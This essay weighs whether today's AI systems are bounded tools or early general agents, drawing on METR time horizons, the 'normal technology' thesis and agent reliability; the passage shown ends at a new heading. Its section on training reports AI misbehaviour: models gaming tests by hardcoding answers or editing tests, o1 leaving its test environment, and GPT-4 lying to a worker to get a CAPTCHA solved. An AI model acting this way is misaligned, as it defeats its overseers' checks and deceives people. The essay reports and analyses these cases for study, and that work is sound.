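# Are today's AI systems bounded tools or precursors of general agents? Limits of cost, mathematics, human dependence and sensing

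## What the dispute is about and the terms it uses

Most of the AI systems that people now use for writing, programming and research run on large language models, which are programs that learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text usefully. Some people regard these systems as tools with firm limits, and expect humans to keep supplying the goals, judgement and money. Others regard them as early, imperfect general agents. They expect the systems' successors to take on most of the work that a capable person can do, and think most of the present limits will pass. The two sides disagree partly about facts and forecasts, and partly because they use words loosely, especially "agent". The disagreement over words shrinks once one looks at what happens when somebody gives a model a job.

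### From a model call to an agent

A model call is one run of a model on an input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the steps for Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Software first cuts the input text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in the model's vocabulary. The model takes in these numbers and produces new ones, one at a time, and the run ends after the software turns those back into text. The provider bills the customer for the tokens the model read and wrote, at a rate that varies by model. Codex is designed to work without memory between calls, so each call has to contain everything relevant, including the whole conversation so far.

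One call to a model is enough to answer a question or draft a letter, but it cannot repair a program on somebody's computer, because the model only receives and returns text. That requires a scaffold, which is the software around a model that calls it repeatedly and gives it memory, tools and instructions. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI, uses "scaffold" and "harness" interchangeably for every part of an agent that is fixed code rather than model output.

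In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, a programmer types "fix the bug in the auth module", meaning the part of the program that checks who is logging in. The scaffold assembles a first input from standing instructions, a list of functions the model may request, the rules on which folders it may change, and the programmer's sentence. The model outputs a request, such as one to open a certain file. The scaffold opens the file, adds its contents to the earlier text and calls the model again. The model now outputs a request to run the program's tests. The scaffold runs them and adds the list of failures. The model then outputs a change to the code and another request to run the tests. If a test still fails, it outputs a further change. The loop stops when the model returns an ordinary message, such as a note that the bug is gone, and the programmer takes over again. A single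 turn of this kind can include hundreds of requests.

Engineers call these requests "tool calls". By "tool" they mean a function that the model can use, whereas in the dispute about AI the word refers to the whole system.

Each call repeats the earlier text, so the total number of tokens the model has to process grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, ten steps mean processing 1,000 + 2,000 + … + 10,000 = 55,000 tokens, of which only 10,000 are new. Caching makes the growth roughly linear by reusing the computation already done on an unchanged opening stretch of text. The context window limits how many tokens, input and output together, one call can hold. When a session gets too long, Codex replaces the full record with a shorter one and continues.

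### Tools, agents and general agents

A tool does a task when asked and leaves the choice of goals and next steps to a person. An agent pursues a goal over many steps, choosing actions and reacting to their results. A general agent can take on most kinds of work a capable person can, including unfamiliar work.

By these definitions, the same model is a tool when a programmer calls it once to explain an error message, and powers an agent when a scaffold calls it forty times to fix the error. Even then, the programmer chose the goal and will decide whether to keep the result, so the agent still resembles a tool at the start and end of the job.

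Definitions of an AI agent differ. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare those of two companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, emphasizes that the model directs its own process and use of tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes a further condition, "little to no human oversight". The login repair easily meets Anthropic's definition, but whether it meets the Singapore one depends on how closely the programmer is watching. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, takes the broadest view. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming*, that his field has for decades viewed all systems as agents, some of them very simple.

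It is more useful to ask how much of an agent a system is than whether it is one. Lassiter and Bent use five dimensions: how far a system perceives and changes its surroundings, whether it learns, how well it works without outside guidance, how well it forms and reaches goals, and whether its memory and intentions stay consistent over time. A system can do well on one dimension and badly on another.

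Generality also comes in degrees, as *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) emphasises, and it can vary separately from autonomy. AlphaGo, which surpassed human players at the board game Go, chose its own moves but could do nothing else. A chatbot can discuss tax law and poetry, but after each reply it waits for the next message. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, which is close to what "general agent" means. They treat AGI as a range on a continuum. Their theoretical measure is a system's average performance over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Nobody can calculate that average, and it has no natural threshold at which generality begins. In their view, current models already exceed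 people in many respects but are still not general enough to count as AGI.

### Time horizon

The time horizon is a much-discussed attempt to quantify this. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* at METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI models can do. They gathered 170 tasks, nearly all from software and machine learning. The easiest, such as picking the shell script out of four file names, take a person a few seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies takes eight hours.

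Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the researchers estimated the times for 21 others. The researchers then ran each model, inside a scaffold, about eight times on every task, marked each run as a success or a failure, and fitted a curve for each model:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model completes a task and t is the time the task takes a person. The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and zero into one half. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the expression inside σ is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon. The parameter β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β at 1 and natural logarithms, a model with a horizon of one hour would succeed on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 20% of four-hour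 tasks. The real curves were similar. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%.

The time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can work unattended (METR, 2026). When models finish a task, they usually do so much faster than a person. Nor does the horizon mean that an AI has an even chance of success on every task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, also by METR, describes an agent built on GPT-5 with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project, comparable to new hires, and the tasks are self-contained and automatically scored, unlike most jobs.

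Horizons also vary greatly by field of work. When METR's researchers applied the method to visual computer use, where the model works from what is on a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed the results of 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks of between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally difficult for models. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tracks how horizons are still rising fast, but a long horizon in software is direct evidence only about software and weaker evidence about generality.

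### Four alleged limits and three kinds of limit

The technology investor Balaji Srinivasan stated the sceptical position compactly in *AI is polytheistic, not monotheistic*, an essay on his website. Part of it goes back at least to June 2025, when an economics blog carried an earlier version as Marginal Revolution's *Balaji on AI* (2025). Four limits are at issue:

1. Every model call costs money, so expense restricts how much AI can do.
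2. AI cannot solve chaotic problems, in which tiny errors of measurement grow until they ruin a forecast, or cryptographic ones, such as reading a coded message without the key.
3. People have to tell AI what to do and then check what it did.
4. AI has no independent senses, and relies on people to notice what is happening in the world and type it in.

Srinivasan grants that future work may overcome these limits, but he also writes that the mathematical one holds "provably". A proof constrains AI very differently from cost, so it helps to sort limits into three kinds.

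A limit in principle follows from mathematics or physics and applies to every system, however much training or computing power it has. The halting problem is an example. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run for ever.

A conjectured limit is one that experts believe in but nobody has proved. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product seems to be very hard, and much encryption relies on this difficulty. Nobody has found a fast method for ordinary computers, but the problem isn't provably hard, because such a method hasn't been ruled out. Such conjectures can be challenged suddenly. Genewein and colleagues mention AI-produced candidate refutations, from 2026, of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how much time any algorithm must need for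 a basic class of logic puzzles.

A contingent limit depends on present prices, designs, equipment or rules that could change. The context window is an example, because engineers chose its size and can choose a larger one. Scaffolds such as Codex already work around it by condensing the record.

Only a limit in principle is sure to last. A conjectured limit may hold for centuries or be disproved next month, and a contingent one lasts as long as its cause, which can be a long time if the cause is a law or the price of electricity. But limits in principle also apply to people. No person can solve the halting problem in general either, unless Roger Penrose is right that the mind may draw on physics that no computer can reproduce, a minority view that Genewein and colleagues note. Nobody concludes from this that people are mere tools. Since the definition of a general agent takes a capable person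 as its standard, a limit that people share cannot show that AI falls short of it, though it does rule out an all-powerful AI.

Even a well-established limit may have little practical effect. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy that physics requires to erase one bit of information, allows about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that better chips could multiply effective computing power roughly a million times before reaching that limit. Mathematical limits often concern the worst case. Turing's theorem rules out only a method that can decide whether any given program halts, and programmers routinely prove that particular programs do. *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes a related objection to the idea that steeply rising computing needs must keep AI weak, arguing that it ignores extra resources and the large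 returns that a small advantage in intelligence can bring.

"Bounded tool" describes what a system can do now, while "precursor of a general agent" is a claim about where its line of development leads, so both can be true of the same system. Genewein and colleagues come close to holding both views. They find that today's models are clearly weak at learning continually, handling very long inputs and planning robustly. They also find no fundamental theoretical obstacle to pushing the present approach well past human level, though they call their arguments neither complete nor conclusive. Srinivasan is more doubtful about this approach. He thinks AI may first have to combine the probabilistic guesswork of current models with the exact logic of conventional software, which he calls an open research problem.

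## The case that today's systems are bounded tools

Srinivasan's essay lists the four limits but leaves much of the supporting argument to other people. The engineer Utkarsh Kanwat, who has built more than a dozen agent systems, explains why agents fail on long jobs. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have the most developed account of why people would stay in charge even as AI improves. Put together, the case looks like this:

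1. Every model call costs money, so an agent runs only as long as somebody will pay for it. This premise is Srinivasan's.
2. Chaotic and cryptographic problems defeat any amount of intelligence. This is Srinivasan's too, and Narayanan extends the point about chaos to a surprising number of other tasks.
3. An agent with a small chance of error at each step fails too often on long jobs to work unsupervised. Kanwat supplies this one.
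4. People have to say what they want and check what they get. Srinivasan states this premise, and Narayanan and Kapoor give most of the reasons for it.
5. AI knows about the present state of the world only what people report to it. This is again from Srinivasan.
6. Useful applications need slow trial and error in the real world, and organisations change slowly, so no advance in a laboratory can suddenly make people unnecessary. Narayanan and Kapoor supply this premise.
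7. At nearly everything important, people working with AI will do better than AI alone, and they can keep AI from gaining power of its own. This one is also Narayanan and Kapoor's.

Therefore AI systems are tools that amplify people, and people will go on supplying the goals and the judgement.

None of these writers makes all of these claims. Narayanan and Kapoor, for instance, think AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, so their case depends much less than Srinivasan's on what AI cannot do.

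### "AI as Normal Technology"

The Knight First Amendment Institute published Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed whole economies without becoming independent actors. They intend the phrase "normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation. They regard AI as a tool that people are able to keep under control and ought to, and their argument needs both of those claims.

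Their prediction rests on limits to how fast three stages can happen. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through the economy. In an example from a review in the law journal Jotwell, a better language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and diffusion happens when law firms adopt the tool in large numbers.

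New technologies have historically taken decades to spread. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same of AI. They give little weight to the fact that 40% of American adults took up generative AI within two years, compared with 20% within three years for personal computers, because a chatbot costs far less than a computer did and the figures don't measure how many hours people use either. Vinsel (2026), taking a historian's view in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, agrees, and finds the way people are adopting generative AI so ordinary that it is boring.

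Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed driving in harder conditions, which yielded better data, but this took over two decades because each round had to be safe. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra distinguishes two causes of delay: developers have to wait for failures to learn from, and people may not want to be guinea pigs in the meantime. Many organisations also depend on knowledge that nobody has written down, so some of the learning has to happen one organisation at a time. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies restrict for good reasons.

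The limits on invention are more speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI researchers have tended to cluster around popular ideas, and for decades neglected neural networks, the basis of today's models. They also refer to an analysis of more than a billion citations, which found that it is harder for new ideas to break through in fields that publish more papers. But they say their argument applies "even if progress in AI methods can be arbitrarily sped up", since the effects on society come from using AI rather than developing it.

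The essay's second half shifts from how intelligent AI may become to how much power it will have, meaning how far it can change its environment. Modern people have nearly the same biology as their distant ancestors but can alter the climate because of their knowledge and tools. Power also depends on the environment in which people deploy an AI system, and they control that environment. Narayanan told a podcast that power is "not just a property of the AI system itself" (quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?*, 2025).

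People who fear losing control to AI worry that capable systems will gain power and then use it against people. Many safety researchers concentrate on the second step and try to give powerful systems the right aims, but Narayanan and Kapoor want to block the first. Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A system should have access only to what its task requires, its actions should be reversible where possible, and it should stop automatically when it crosses a preset threshold. They do not want to require a person to approve every action, because they expect that the person would end up approving actions without checking them, or that the firm would lose out to a less careful competitor. People have to build and maintain these bounds, since they do not follow from mathematics.

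Third, Narayanan and Kapoor think we should compare a future AI with people who also have AI, rather than with an unaided person, as people often do when they imagine superintelligence. They see no useful sense in which "AI is more intelligent than people acting with the help of AI". Chess is an exception, because fast calculation matters so much that a person paired with a program can hardly do better than accept its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few important tasks to be like that. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers already automate the fast part and leave people in charge of the whole.

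They also make two predictions that can be used to judge their view, one about forecasting and one about persuasion. They predict that AI will not be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They give little weight to existing tests of persuasion, some of which only asked people whether they believed a claim, while others put as little as a £20 bonus at stake.

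### What Narayanan and Kapoor have added in 2026

The essay had expected AI to take over AI research gradually, without a single moment at which it starts improving itself. By July 2026, the essay's framework explicitly depended on no such moment having occurred. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to the International Conference on Machine Learning, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own better successors. He takes that prospect seriously but denies that it would quickly put everyone out of work. He thinks people conflate four things that need not arrive together: self-improving AI, humanlike AI, AI that transforms the economy, and superintelligence. A self-improving AI might design a cancer drug, but the drug would still need clinical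 trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

Narayanan also concedes that people who say artificial general intelligence is already here are right in one sense. He thinks existing models are capable enough to transform the economy over a couple of decades, if firms, regulators and professions do the slow work of adapting. His case therefore depends more on the speed limits and less on the models' shortcomings.

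One shortcoming he still stresses is reliability. Suppose an agent succeeds on 70% of a set of tasks. It may always succeed on the same 70%, so a firm can give it only those tasks, or it may fail unpredictably on any task 30% of the time, which makes it nearly useless without supervision. None of the agent benchmarks his team examined distinguished between these cases. The team therefore measured how consistent agents are, how they cope with small changes in their surroundings, whether they can tell that they have failed, and how much damage their failures do. Across models that three leading companies released over about two years, accuracy rose dramatically, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points.

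From this Narayanan concludes that, "for the time being", an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, doing high-stakes work, and running without supervision. A general-purpose agent that does high-stakes work therefore needs a person to supervise it. This is probably the best short statement of the bounded view from 2026.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post by Kapoor and Narayanan in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, describes a new experiment in which their group gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, one question each, and asked the papers' authors to judge what the agents wrote. According to Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a report by *Nature*, the agents ran on the model Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each paper. One agent had to find a way to control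 a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other had to find a way to detect faults in a type of neural network. The papers' authors scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

The agents managed the engineering but failed at judgement. They ran hundreds of experiments in a few days without getting stuck on errors, and their literature reviews were respectable. But both dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day, based on poor or artificial data, and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. When they used software to review their drafts, it produced many of the objections that the experts later made, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their budget for model calls unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

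Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that a machine had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this, and also that they are known for a particular position on the question. The scaffold, rather than the model, may have caused some of the failures. However, Owen and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, reached a similar result by another method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* tested whether recent models could come up with a training technique as good as one from a human-written paper they had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains. This test used a performance score instead of the judgement of rival authors, but it too had a small sample, covering only one human invention.

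In November, Kapoor and Narayanan announced a research organisation, STABL, with their colleague Rishi Bommasani. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call advanced AI transformative, but they think slow human and organisational change will limit its effects more than any lack of capability. They also see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check success and open-ended ones where it can't.

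### The builders' version

Kanwat reached a similar view from experience. In mid-2025, when many companies were promising a "year of agents", he wrote that he was betting against agents while building them. His central argument, as Jacobs reports in *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents*, is that production software needs to work more than 99.9% of the time and that errors compound over the steps of a job.

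If each step of a job succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the job, then a job of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. A 20-step job succeeds 36% of the time if p is 95%, and 82% of the time if p is 99%. For the job to succeed 99.9% of the time, p would have to be 99.995%.

Kanwat concluded that the successful products would be small. Gustafson, in *Why I'm Betting Against AI Agents in 2025 (Despite Building Them)*, highlights Kanwat's prediction that the winners will build "constrained, domain-specific tools that use AI for the hard parts" and leave critical decisions to people or strict rules. Many of these tools would count as agents under the definitions used here, since they choose some of their own steps. They are bounded because their jobs are short and somebody has decided in advance where they must stop.

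This proved a good forecast for 2025. In January of that year, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that agents might soon "join the workforce". A year later, Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, explained why they had not.

The mathematical argument that errors compound is weaker than it looks, because it assumes that failed steps aren't repaired, and real agents can often repair them. Suppose an agent notices 90% of its failures and gets one more attempt at each, again with a 95% chance of success. Each step then succeeds 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 99.3% of the time, and the 20-step job succeeds 86% of the time instead of 36%. That is still well short of 99.9%, but more attempts and better checks would raise it further. The formula therefore doesn't set a general limit on how reliable agents can be.

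In May 2026, Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system from a single prompt. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that the "single prompt" ran to many thousands of lines, that Google did not define what counted as human intervention, and that it released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that the project added to "mounting evidence", contrary to what Kanwat's formula suggests, that agents can work on certain kinds of task for very long periods, with little or no help, without getting stuck.

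Kanwat's advice about where to keep people has held up better, and Narayanan's rule of two properties out of three nearly restates it. OpenAI's own figures also show how uneven agents still are. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reports that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). OpenAI still described people as central to its work. Shipper, in *After Automation*, writes that his company of almost 30 people has automated everything it can and has more human work to do than ever. One firm's experience can't show how much of that work AI created and how much came from the business growing.

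### What critics say about the thesis as a whole

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) partly agrees that AI is normal. He finds that the economic figures fit that view so far, since growth is average, unemployment is low, and jobs that looked vulnerable are still growing. He disagrees about the danger. AI models develop abilities that even their makers did not foresee, including some useful for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Thompson thinks this may justify governments in keeping some products off the market. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that their optimism about misuse depends on whether defenders can gain more from AI than attackers do, and never depended on slow diffusion. They admit that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption therefore protects jobs much better than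 computer networks. A dangerous technology can still be a tool, so Thompson's objection counts more against calling AI "normal" than against the view that people remain in charge.

A second objection is that the thesis makes a slow change sound like a small one. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts much of what the thesis says about benchmarks, reliability and diffusion, but argues that a slow change can still be wholly different in kind from earlier ones. Narayanan and Kapoor would agree that the change is large, since they compare it to the industrial revolution. The disagreement is over whether "normal" can describe a technology that may one day handle adoption and management as well as the work itself. Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, rejects the label for a different reason, objecting to treating AI as normal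 at all.

Others have called the thesis a tautology. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, answer that rival worldviews can each seem tautological to the people who hold them, and that theirs contradicts the superintelligence view. They also criticised readers who adopted their view after the disappointing release of GPT-5, arguing that one product should not change anyone's mind about the course of AI. By the same reasoning, a spectacular release could not count for much against their view. Their prediction also unfolds over decades, so it is hard to refute within a few years.

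### Which premises would have to last

The argument can support the modest claim that the systems of December 2026 are bounded tools if its premises are true now, and several of them clearly are in part. To support the broader claim that AI as such is bounded, the premises would also have to stay true, and most of them give no reason to expect that.

The mathematical premise is the most likely to last, but it applies to people too, so it can't establish that today's systems are bounded tools. Cost and the lack of senses are limits that could change. The speed limits may well persist, but they concern how quickly AI changes the world more than what AI is. A general agent would still be a general agent if the economy were slow to employ it. Poor reliability would support the conclusion only if it were permanent, and the recent gains, though small, already suggest it isn't.

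The argument that people must set AI's goals and check its results combines two claims. The first is that AI lacks the judgement to do these things well, which could change. The second is that people are entitled to decide what happens and must answer for it. This could remain true however capable AI becomes, because competence alone does not confer authority.

The case depends mostly on the premise that people with AI will outdo AI alone. They can hardly do worse, trivially, since a person can always just accept the machine's answer. But then the person adds nothing, as in chess, and an employer has a reason to save the salary. The premise has to mean that people keep contributing something of value. The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the entire dispute is about whether AI can come to cover the full range of human ability, and that nobody has explained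 why it couldn't. Developers could pay people to let them record any task and train the next model on the recordings. The failed research papers suggest one difficulty with that plan, since a recording captures what a researcher did but not necessarily how the researcher knew which idea to drop. That difficulty is a reason to expect delay, but it is far from proof that AI can't cover the full range.

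People who hold the premise also don't claim that it will always be true. Narayanan describes a race between people who use AI and AI acting alone. He thinks people can win it, but allows that this may become impossible in some distant future. He says a world in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people would be dystopian, whether or not the systems had good aims, and that preventing it will take policy and hard political work. He is arguing for keeping AI a tool, which implies that it could become something else.

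## The case that today's systems are precursors of general agents

People who see today's systems as early general agents point out that time horizons are growing fast, that training on hard tasks turns models into agents, and that the mathematical limits sceptics cite also apply to people. A Google DeepMind study describes what might drive further development and what might stop it.

### The trend in time horizons

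The argument from trend needs four premises:

1. Longer tasks demand more of an agent: more planning, more recovery from mistakes and more decisions that nobody spelled out in advance.
2. The length of task that models can complete has grown exponentially for years.
3. This growth will continue until it reaches projects of months or years.
4. What holds for the tasks in the test will hold, perhaps with a delay, for most other work.

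Therefore today's systems are early versions of agents that can do most of what a capable person does. Forecasters rely heavily on this argument. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, called METR's series "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

The second premise has good support. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and METR put the doubling time at seven months. Models then improved so quickly that, even after METR enlarged its task collection in January 2026, it still had relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do (METR, 2026). By May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

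Kinniment and colleagues therefore built a harder set for METR's November 2026 update, with some open-ended tasks and others that would take people much longer. On the tasks with checkable answers, the best public models now have horizons of up to 27 hours, or three to four working days, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted them.

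A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. A working year is roughly 2,000 hours, or 74 times 27 hours, so reaching it would take a little over six doublings. If that pace held, models would have a one-year horizon in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028. At the older pace of seven months per doubling, they would reach it in mid-2030. The choice of pace therefore matters less than whether the growth continues at all, which the data can't show. The essay *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, estimated growth at tenfold a year but predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success) took up a sizeable share of spending on computing. METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

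The acceleration also appears outside METR's data. Epoch AI examined four measures of capability and found strong evidence of a speed-up in three: METR's horizons, an index that combines many benchmarks, and an index of mathematics tests. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. In January 2026, when the record was about five hours, Ajeya Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecast much too conservative. But the confidence interval for that score ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. November's 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR had changed the tasks by then, so the two figures are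 only roughly comparable.

Part of the uncertainty comes from the human times, which METR treats as exactly known even though some rest on a few attempts or on an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included this uncertainty in the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. The doubling time is less sensitive because it depends on the ratios between horizons. If every human time were twice its true value, every horizon would be too, and the ratio of this year's horizon to last year's would stay the same. Only an error that changes with task length would affect the trend. For example, METR may have given its harder tasks to stronger people, who finish faster. That would make recent horizons too short and the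 true growth even faster, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to check. Errors in the human times could also make horizons too long. In March, METR (2026) estimated that noise in these times might be inflating the best models' horizons by about 30%, and could not rule out anything from zero to 60%.

A more basic difficulty, which Lewis (2026) raises in *General capability*, is that AI capability has no natural unit, as temperature has degrees, so nobody can say whether it is growing exponentially. Horizons that double regularly form a steep curve when plotted in hours but a straight line when plotted as logarithms. This is a good reason to distrust claims such as "AI became twice as capable this year". But the argument from trend only needs horizons to reach the length of real projects, and hours of human work are a sensible unit for that.

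### Whether the trend carries over to other work

The fourth premise is the weakest. Nearly all the evidence for the trend comes from software and related work that a computer can check. AI systems would plausibly improve at such work first, because reinforcement learning needs a signal of success. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that code and mathematics supply this signal automatically, whereas the choice of a new research direction may not prove right or wrong for years.

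METR's update included a few judgement tasks to test this. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations that METR could use in its own research. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that METR's staff found none of the designs good enough to use. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. On the design task, Claude Opus 5.5 came out "borderline above the bar", an improvement on a year earlier, when every model was "clearly below the bar". But there are too few of these tasks to fit a trend, and the figures for how long people take on tasks in the new set are mostly estimates.

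How the work is graded also matters, because code can pass every test and still be unfit to use. METR reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when someone judges the result as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside their own companies. He used the shorter horizons for 80% success, which for real research tasks were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates for the same models based on METR's chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Those based on *AI 2027* were more than 100 times as long as the companies' figures. Naam suspects a selection effect, because people who build automatically marked benchmarks tend to pick clear-cut tasks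 and leave out the messier ones found in ordinary work.

Two things weaken the comparison. Naam inferred these models' METR horizons from their scores on a general index of capability, rather than using measured horizons. And some of the tasks that employees give an agent may be impossible, an objection Naam addresses in an addendum. If 15% of them were, a model would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall, so its 80% horizon could be very short even if it were good at everything feasible. Still, these flaws would have to be very large to explain a factor of 33. Even OpenAI says that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original ones. The models' performance also varies within a single company's research. Udinmwen reports that they succeed 79% of the time at checking training runs, far more often than at complex coding.

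Even so, this gap does not necessarily refute the argument from trend. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, starting from different levels. If real work improves at the same rate as the benchmark, a 41-fold gap is between five and six doublings, or a delay of about 19 months. If it improves more slowly, the gap widens and the benchmark is of little use for predicting when general agents will arrive. Naam believes this is happening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. His evidence covers only four months at one company. Several years of such figures from several companies would nearly settle whether real work is improving more slowly.

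### What training on hard tasks produces

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the idea that AI is a tool. Their argument, in the online supplement *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, is based on how models are made. Engineers train a model rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and training strengthens whatever earned the reward, including behaviour that nobody wanted. On a long and difficult task, a model earns the reward by keeping to the goal, getting around obstacles and trying again after a failure. So as developers train models to be more effective, the models "tend to get more driven". Companies have a strong incentive to continue because customers want systems that finish the job.

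Yudkowsky and Soares's clearest evidence is that AI models cheat. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, sometimes passed a programming test by returning the exact values the test expected, without solving the general problem, and sometimes changed the test. Some users said it scattered these fake solutions across different files, where they were harder to find. Nobody had asked the model to cheat, but training that rewards passing tests rewards undetected cheating as much as real solutions. Yudkowsky and Soares also cite OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to repair a broken test, and GPT-4, which told a human worker that it had a vision impairment to get him to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots.

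This kind of training has since increased. Genewein and colleagues note that the later stages of training, which often consist of artificial tasks with rewards, have begun to use as much computing power as the original training on text, or more. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the mechanism, newer models should be more agent-like than the ones they describe.

Perhaps the best objection is that pursuing a goal within a task is different from having goals of one's own. In each of these cases, someone gave the model a task, and it found an unwelcome way to do it. A model that rigs a test tries persistently to pass it, but it need not have any goals after the session ends. Training that rewards success on one task at a time could produce systems like this. Some of the evidence also has a more mundane explanation. Yudkowsky and Soares mention models that make up answers after being told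 to say "I don't know", and they attribute this to imitation of the training text. These models fail to follow instructions, as a faulty tool might, but that isn't a sign of drive.

The objection weakens the book's conclusion more than it weakens the claim that today's systems are precursors. An AI takeover requires systems with lasting aims that conflict with ours, but a general agent doesn't need such aims because its goal can come from an employer, as it does for most people. The argument from training therefore still explains well why models become agents. It explains much less well why they would become general, because rewards are most plentiful for tasks whose results a computer can check. We would need to know whether persistence learned on programming tasks also helps a model plan a clinical trial or negotiate a lease.

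### Limits that people share

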